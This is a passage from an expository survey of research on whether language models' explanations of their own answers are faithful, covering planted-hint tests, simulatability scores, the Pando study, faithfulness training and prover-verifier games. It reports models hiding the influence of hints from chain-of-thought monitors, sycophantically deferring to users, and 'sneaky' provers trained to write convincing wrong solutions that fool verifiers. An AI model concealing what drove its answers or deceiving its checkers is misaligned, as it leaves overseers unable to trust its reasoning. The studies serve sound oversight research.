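One reason is that, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a decision when all eight attempts at it are wrong, because every attempt earns 0 and so every advantage is 0. This happens most often where the model is confidently mistaken, which is where it most needs to improve.

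The test of dependence was also flawed. Cutting off the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, so any disruption pushes it towards speaking. A model could therefore earn the bonus because it needs some text in that position, regardless of its content. When Mendi and Bent compared the cut-off reasoning with the filler, the content had a real but modest effect.

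Yu and colleagues reported no such comparison with filler, so some of their gain in causal importance might have the same cause. But rewarding causal importance also raised sufficiency, which depends on what a second model can work out from the text. Filler would not raise sufficiency, so at least part of the improvement was probably in the reasoning itself.

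## What a model's own explanation reveals, and what access to its internals adds

A language model will explain any answer on request, without anyone looking inside the network. If these explanations were reliably faithful, the network's opacity would matter much less, because a user could ask which parts of the input led to the answer. Tests that alter the chain of thought don't settle whether explanations are faithful, because an answer can depend on both the written reasoning and something it leaves out.

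### Sarkar's argument against self-explanation

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of its own output cannot describe how the output arose. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts, word by word, a text that suits the request. It does not look up the weights, activations or training data behind the first output. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but the model still has no record of the process to draw on.

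Sarkar still thinks these texts can be useful, for instance to someone who needs to know what a spreadsheet formula written by a model does.

The argument shows that self-explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, but it doesn't rule out faithful ones. The network that writes the explanation has the same weights as the one that gave the answer, so whatever made it favour income over debt is still there. If the answer and explanation are in the same conversation, the network can also attend to internal results it computed while reading the question. Sarkar also counts LIME and SHAP as true explanations, although both work by running a model and recording its outputs. Researchers can check self-explanations against the same kind of evidence.

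*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the same doubts about introspection as Sarkar. It also questions whether existing tests of faithfulness suit language models, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

### Planted hints

One way to test a model's explanation of its own answer is to add a hint to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. Young (*Lie to Me*, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as an answer attributed to an expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

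Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, another language model judged whether the chain of thought showed that the answer relied on the hint. The table gives the results for the five hints that added text to the prompt.

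| What the hint claimed | Reasoning credited the hint (%) |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4 |

Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend heavily on how the hints are worded and which judge is used. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's more explicit hints, almost twice its earlier figure. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% under the main judge and 98.9% under a second classifier that accepted certain keywords as enough.

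Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. Alternatively, a model asked to select one option may just write a short answer. In both cases, someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

The location of a hint matters too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics. The information appeared, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision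 to tailor the answer to it.

Every model recorded such decisions less often when the information came from a tool than from a message, and less often when it had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, which would make the reasoning look less complete than it was. But the pattern is worrying for software agents that read a user's files, because they get most of their information from tools.

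Outcome rewards can make a model rely more on hints that it rarely mentions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of them correct, so the model could score about 75% by copying. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model came to follow wrong hints much more often but still rarely mentioned them.

Planted hints test for one kind of omission, a model's failure to mention the hint in its explanation, and only when the model follows the hint. As models become harder to mislead, the test has fewer cases to measure.

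### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Counterfactual simulatability doesn't need a trick. A predictor sees a model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a slightly different one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If the explanation describes how the model decides, the second guess should be right more often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the improvement into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

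NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a model predicts that an employee will quit, and its explanation gives low pay as the decisive factor. Predictors then guess what the model would predict for similar employees. If they are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An NSG of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means they misled the predictors overall.

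The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, corresponding to raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Average NSG was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

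Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But a predictor that always guessed Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid active intervention because the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the four men.

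That example looks like a concealed bias, but most of the misleading explanations did not. In the income task, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, and no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information. These results are averages, so they don't rule out concealment in a particular case.

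A model can also have a high NSG while following a bad policy. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses simulatability as a training goal, gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but if the model describes it accurately, an auditor can predict exactly which requests the model will wrongly refuse or accept.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

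Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about itself that outsiders can't get from its inputs and outputs, its own explanation should help the predictor more than the replacement does.

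NSG was higher with the models' own explanations than with the outsiders' for all five families of models. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% compared with 31.7%. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% compared with 33.2%. The Gemma models write no separate reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it.

This is evidence against the strongest version of Sarkar's claim, because the explanations contained something specific to the model that wrote them. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, presumably because capable models judge such cases in similar ways. The remaining benefit could arise without a model observing its own computation. A network that weighs age unusually heavily may both decide by age and tend to mention age in its explanations.

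### What people gain, and the effect of model size

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the same study, language models that were strong predictors improved by about 15 percentage points, and weak ones by about 30.

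The participants' comments help explain the difference. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. They were of little use when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led participants to abandon a correct guess.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation, in which a model classifies a text, such as a film review, and then edits it as little as possible to change its own classification. The explanation counts as faithful if the model classifies the edited text differently. Across ten models, each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

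The researchers also asked the model to identify the key evidence before editing. This made the edits smaller, and they matched the evidence people had marked more closely, but they changed the model's classification less often. So a prompt can make an explanation look better to people while making it less faithful.

Other studies found a weaker effect of size. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones, and Young found almost no relation between a model's size and whether it mentioned hints. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Changing "dull" to "gripping" would reverse almost any model's verdict on a review, so success in the editing test depends largely on skill with language, which improves with size, while mentioning a hint takes little skill.

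### Pando: models with a known decision rule

All these studies infer a model's reasons from its behaviour, because nobody knows what the true reasons were. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training models to follow rules the researchers had chosen. They made 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each version learned a random decision tree that used between one and four of ten input fields to answer yes or no. The questions were about buying a car, choosing a film, and whether an AI system would violate a safety policy under different levels of oversight.

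The versions differed in what they learned to say about their decisions:

- Faithful. The model gives the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- Unfaithful. The model confidently gives a reason from a decoy rule that shares no fields with the true one.
- No explanation. The model learns only to answer yes or no.

A predictor then received ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. GPT-5.1 wrote its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it. Some predictors received only the ten decisions, while others also received the model's rationale for each one or the output of one tool for reading the network's internals.

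Before giving the results, Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any such tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the rationales, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer beyond what the examples, the rationales and the new input already provide. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise an ideal predictor's accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. For comparison, 0.69 nats would settle a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If the rationales already state the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help an ideal predictor. A real predictor may overlook a pattern in the examples, and a tool can help by pointing it out.

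The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. Most figures have a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's rationales | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
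| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Faithful rationales were at least as useful as any tool. They might have been more useful if the researchers had not cut each one off after ten tokens and if each had covered more than one path through the tree. Unfaithful rationales appeared to do slight harm, and predictors who read them named the decoy fields more often than expected by chance.

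Only the gradient and relevance patching helped consistently. The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to each field, and relevance patching, a related method, traces the answer's score back to the fields. The other three tools also had full access to the network but helped little or not at all. The logit lens translates the network's intermediate results into words, the sparse autoencoder picks out patterns of activity, and circuit tracing maps the connections between such patterns.

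To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several of these methods gave each field. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens mostly showed that the network had encoded a field such as colour, which the network does whether or not colour affects the decision.

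Relevance patching, the best tool, was more useful for finding the right fields than for predicting decisions. Without explanations, it raised the F1 score for identifying fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100 but raised prediction accuracy by less than five percentage points, because a predictor also needs the thresholds and the order of the questions. When rules used four fields, no method predicted more than about 61% of decisions correctly. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours and 78 experiments trying to improve on relevance patching and gained only one or two points.

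These were small models with simple planted rules, and the predictors couldn't choose which examples to see. Larger models may be harder to interpret, but an auditor who can choose the examples would have an easier task. No predictor in the main comparison had both the rationales and a tool, so it shows what internals can provide in place of a rationale, but tests only indirectly whether they help someone notice a false rationale. The improvement in finding the right fields suggests that they could, since an auditor could compare the fields a tool highlights with those a rationale names.

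### Training models to explain themselves better

In *Pando*, training made models give faithful or unfaithful rationales at the researchers' choice, but the researchers knew the rule. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe a method for models whose rules are unknown:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
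2. A second model reads the first chain of thought and predicts the answer to the version without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes faithful chains of thought more likely and unfaithful ones less likely.

The quantity that training minimises for each pair is

−R × log p(faithful chain) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful chain))

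where p is the probability that the model writes the chain and its answer. The weight R depends on whether the chain helped or misled the second model, compared with seeing only the answer.

Hase and Potts then tested how well a monitor reading the chain of thought could tell when a cue had changed the answer. They scored it by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it flagged and the share of other answers it cleared. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning her opinion. Afterwards, it wrote in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate but that it would adjust its response to her view, and it gave the same answer as before.

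Training made the model's deference to the user visible but didn't stop it. Training also usually lowered accuracy on the questions by one or two percentage points. Hase and Potts expect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent this loss, but they haven't tested it.

The gains depended on the type of change. Accuracy at predicting the model's answer rose by only about two points when the altered question was a general variation instead of the same question without a cue. On two of the four datasets, that improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training also did little for cues against an option. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of one. The large gains may therefore reflect a fairly specific skill at reporting a familiar kind of influence. Model size mattered more after training than before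 it. On cues not used in training, Qwen3-4B rose from 35% to 61% and Qwen3-235B from 35% to 70%.

A more faithful chain of thought doesn't necessarily produce a more informative final answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* by asking models to end each response with a line naming any supplied information that the answer relied on. They then ran each question four more times without the user's suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer originally but at most once in the four reruns.

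When a suggestion influenced their answers, nine of eleven leading models credited it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. It was therefore right in 71% of the first kind of case and 35% of the second, which average to a balanced accuracy of 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy reached 74% in the reasoning but stayed at 50% in the final answer.

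The paper's own method, CREDIT, trains the model directly on the final line, using the reruns to determine the correct content. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 49% to 86%, with no clear loss of accuracy on the questions. Some of this gain is easy to achieve, because crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it already works quite well. But CREDIT also reached 77% on answers that all matched the suggestion, where this shortcut doesn't help. The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of information, and training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's accuracy at crediting software tools from 72% to 53%.

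### Whether training reaches the process behind the answer

A model could learn to write better explanations without linking them to the process that produces its answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a link in Qwen3-8B. They trained the model to state how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using correct statements about an earlier version of the model. A penalty kept its behaviour close to that version's, but some of its answers still changed. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although the training data described only the old. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

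The researchers then copied the network's internal activity from one question into another and measured how far this shifted both the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is inevitable because both outputs depend on the same question. The difference between the models is therefore better evidence than the high correlation alone that the explanation had come to use some of the computation behind the answer, which Sarkar's argument doesn't allow for.

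### Obtaining an explanation and checking it

An opaque model can provide a useful explanation. The explanations in the NSG study came from opaque models, and both counterfactual simulation training and CREDIT use only a model's inputs and outputs. A transparent model, such as a rule list, is needed when someone must have a guarantee that the explanation is faithful in every case, because a self-explanation that is faithful on average may still be false for one applicant.

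Readers need knowledge of the subject to check an explanation of why an answer is correct. If an explanation instead identifies which inputs mattered, a user can check it by changing those inputs and running the model again. For example, rerunning a loan application with a different postcode would show that the postcode caused a refusal the bank had blamed on debt. Zhou and colleagues recommend such reruns for high-stakes uses. They require permission to run the model but no access to its internals.

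When several inputs may matter together, the number of reruns needed to test them grows quickly, and internals can help show which inputs to test, as the gradient did in *Pando*. Internals are also necessary when an explanation describes a method. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. That explanation fits the answer 95 as well as the true one does, and changing the numbers would not distinguish the two methods wherever both give the right sum.

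A model's internals can sometimes reveal an influence that its written reasoning leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were as accurate at predicting whether it would use a hint as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. After the reasoning, the probes were more accurate. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues similarly train a classifier on a word-by-word account of what each layer represents, to find where reasoning becomes unfaithful. To train such classifiers, however, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the hint mattered or the reasoning was faithful. They can find out whether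 a hint mattered by removing it and running the model again.

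## Training a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this property legibility. Solutions are legible if readers accept the correct ones and reject wrong ones that look similar.

OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with little time to judge these solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did on solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model.

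### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between two models. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the game for yes-or-no problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

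The prover's prompt gives it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
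2. A fresh copy of the prover learns both roles by reinforcement learning against this verifier.
3. The prover's new solutions, including wrong ones that fooled the verifier, join the examples for the next round.

A trick that works in one round therefore tends to fail in the next. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws.

The reward depends on V′, which is how far a solution's score is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

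- V′ if the score is above average and the solution fits the role
- −V′ if the score is above average but the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if the score is average or lower.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first and third are correct. The average is 0.5, so the rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The third solution, which is correct but unconvincing, gets a lower reward than the second, which is wrong but convincing.

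Kirchner and colleagues gave priority to convincing the verifier because a reward that put correctness first worked less well. Under that reward, the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without checking the maths. But putting persuasion first may have made the helpful prover less accurate.

### Completeness and soundness

The game's goal has two parts, both borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak checker can test claims from a powerful source it doesn't trust. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution.

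- Completeness. For every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness. For every problem x and every prover s of the same kind as h, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the task is to find the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, she is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. Completeness requires the helpful prover to reach 45, for instance with "3 × 3 = 9, and 5 × 9 = 45", and the verifier to accept the solution. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Soundness requires the verifier to reject both of these solutions and any other wrong one that such a prover could write. A verifier therefore can't meet both requirements by accepting every solution or by rejecting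 every solution.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which no real model is, and training may not find the equilibrium anyway. They therefore tested soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, though a different attack might have.

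The verifier's size also matters. Training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover produced repetitive nonsense, and when the two were the same size, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. A verifier also needs knowledge of the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used one language model to question another's answers to graduate-level science problems, and this worked well in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge of the subject to keep challenging the answers.

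### What people could check

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scrap paper. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, although the prover had become much more accurate. This is encouraging because the training used a small model's scores and no human judgements of clarity.

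The wrong solutions in that test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test shows little about deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

### The legibility tax

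The helpful prover was about 60% accurate on school maths, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The name follows Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which uses "performance tax" for the performance a model loses when developers align it. Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the loss, because the prover had to find the answer and present it clearly in the same text.

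Later studies of other models suggest that the size of any such tax depends on the training. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 12 models' reasoning to two much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to the weak ones (rank correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the most accurate, ranked first. In maths, weak models were also better at judging whether reasoning was correct when it came from a model that scored well on this measure. For science questions, this link did not hold up once the researchers accounted for length.

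In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off partway and added a reward if a smaller model could continue it to the correct answer. Accuracy was 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 89.4% for outcome rewards alone, and 14.8% compared with 11.6% on a much harder set of competition problems. So writing for a weaker reader need not reduce accuracy. But the method doesn't include training a model to write convincing wrong solutions, and reasoning that helps a small model finish a problem won't necessarily help it spot a wrong solution.

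### One model to solve, another to rewrite

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its reasoning into a clear solution. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only to produce correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's text. In its main role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

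This changes the definition of completeness. The verifier must still accept every correct solution, but the translator doesn't have to be right about every problem, because it can't correct the solver. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems.

| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

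The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the system lost just one correct answer as a result. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which makes this result less impressive. Making the solution easier to check is harder, and Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translator achieved this. They observed only that the rewrites were generally shorter and better structured.

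One example casts doubt on whether shorter rewrites are easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver wrote that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator's version gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version contained the same two steps but answered 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

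The ordinary game's 22.3% accuracy is also a poor measure of the tax. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also stopped the game's training at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. All their models were small. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

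The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator must write up those answers too. Kim and Lee tried to discourage the translator from making wrong answers convincing. When the solver is wrong, a rewrite that scores above average loses points in proportion to how far above average it is, but one that scores below average always loses 2 points. Each problem has four rewrites, and their scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so an above-average rewrite can lose at most about 1.7 points. As published, the reward therefore still favours the more convincing rewrites of a wrong answer. The verifier has to catch these rewrites, and Kim and Lee don't report how often it does.

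### Checking an answer without knowing how the model found it

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calls the general aim "verifiability without transparency". It sets out when a person can rely on a series of small checks, even if the model is trying to deceive them and they sometimes make mistakes. One example is a known test for checking matrix multiplication (matrices are grids of numbers). If a model claims that C is the product of A and B, the reader picks a random column r of zeros and ones, works out A(Br), and compares it with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

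A wrong product therefore passes five such tests at most 1 time in 32 if the reader makes no mistakes. More tests make this rarer, but they also give the reader more chances to reject a correct product by mistake. A reader who makes a mistake in 2% of tests has about a 10% chance of making at least one in five tests.

The guarantee comes from the random choice of r, so it holds however the model found C. A trained verifier for word problems has no such guarantee, and the only evidence that it is reliable is the attacks it has withstood so far.

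A solution that passes these checks may still reveal nothing about how the model found the answer. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but they mean only that its answer matches the solver's. They also prompt it to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't check this. If a solver had found the library total as 4 × 42 = 168, the translator could earn the full reward by writing 42 + 126 = 168, which is correct but unfaithful to the solver's method.

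Even in the solver's own text, readers can't easily tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by having a model continue its reasoning many times from before and after that step. In one geometry solution, two steps in which the model looked for its own errors read almost alike, but one had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read such solutions were only partly able to pick out the important steps, and even with special training they did poorly when the final answer was correct.

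Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, getting a correct answer matters more than understanding how the model reached it. But a translator trained this way could write the second bank's letter, which blamed the loan applicant's debt instead of her postcode.

Separating the solver from the translator has one advantage for faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look clear could teach a model to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the solver doesn't have to be trained this way, and an auditor could then read its original text as well as the rewrite. But outsiders often can't see the original. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the companies provided only summaries of those models' reasoning.

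## Using transparency to find and repair a model's errors

Someone who receives a single answer can only check it, accept it or reject it. Developers can also change the model that produced the answer, and a hospital or bank can refuse to use the model. Transparency helps developers and institutions if it leads them to mistakes that testing would miss. Some philosophers and doctors think good testing is enough.

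### The case for relying on accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why.
2. When people know little about causes, their causal explanations are often misleading. This applies especially to models, which learn associations rather than causes.
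3. Doctors accept a drug once trials show that it helps patients, even if nobody understands how it works.
4. They should judge a model by the same standard, ideally in a randomised trial, and its opacity should not count against it.

London adds that patients can suffer missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests when doctors choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain (quoted in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need!*).

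In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, thinks that engineers need explanations to debug their models, but that medical staff don't always need them. If a model predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours, the staff need to call the family, and for that they only need to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times. One such model relied on signs like a visit from a priest, which predicts death without causing it. Shah worries that doctors who saw this explanation would stop using an accurate model. He also thinks the law should require explanations when a model automatically denies people loans or bail.

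Under a related view, Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a model's output if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability includes validation, robustness tests, a record of past use and expert knowledge. Buijsman illustrates the role of expert knowledge with a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. The system might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

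These arguments don't justify trusting a model that is often wrong. If Shah's model were right six times out of ten, the staff would wrongly tell four families in ten that a relative was about to die. London's argument might still be a reason to prefer such a model to doctors who do even worse, but not a reason to believe its predictions. Grote finds a similar weakness in Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, which only requires a reliable model to be right more often than an unreliable one. A model slightly better than a very poor one would then count as reliable.

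### When the accuracy figure is misleading

A model also has to be accurate where people will use it. Grote points out that researchers often expect a drug's effects to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many photographs unusable. Several models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays scored well by relying on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

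Testing on new cases won't expose a false cue if the new cases contain it too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that this is common, because developers usually split one collection of data into training and test sets. Suppose a hospital's tag appears on 90% of the X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. A model that reads only the tag will be 90% accurate on the test set. At a clinic that doesn't tag its X-rays, the model will classify every patient as healthy.

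Testing the model on X-rays from several hospitals would reveal its reliance on the tag, and a supporter of London could argue that better testing is therefore the remedy. But testers must first think of the right test, and seeing what a model relies on can suggest one.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

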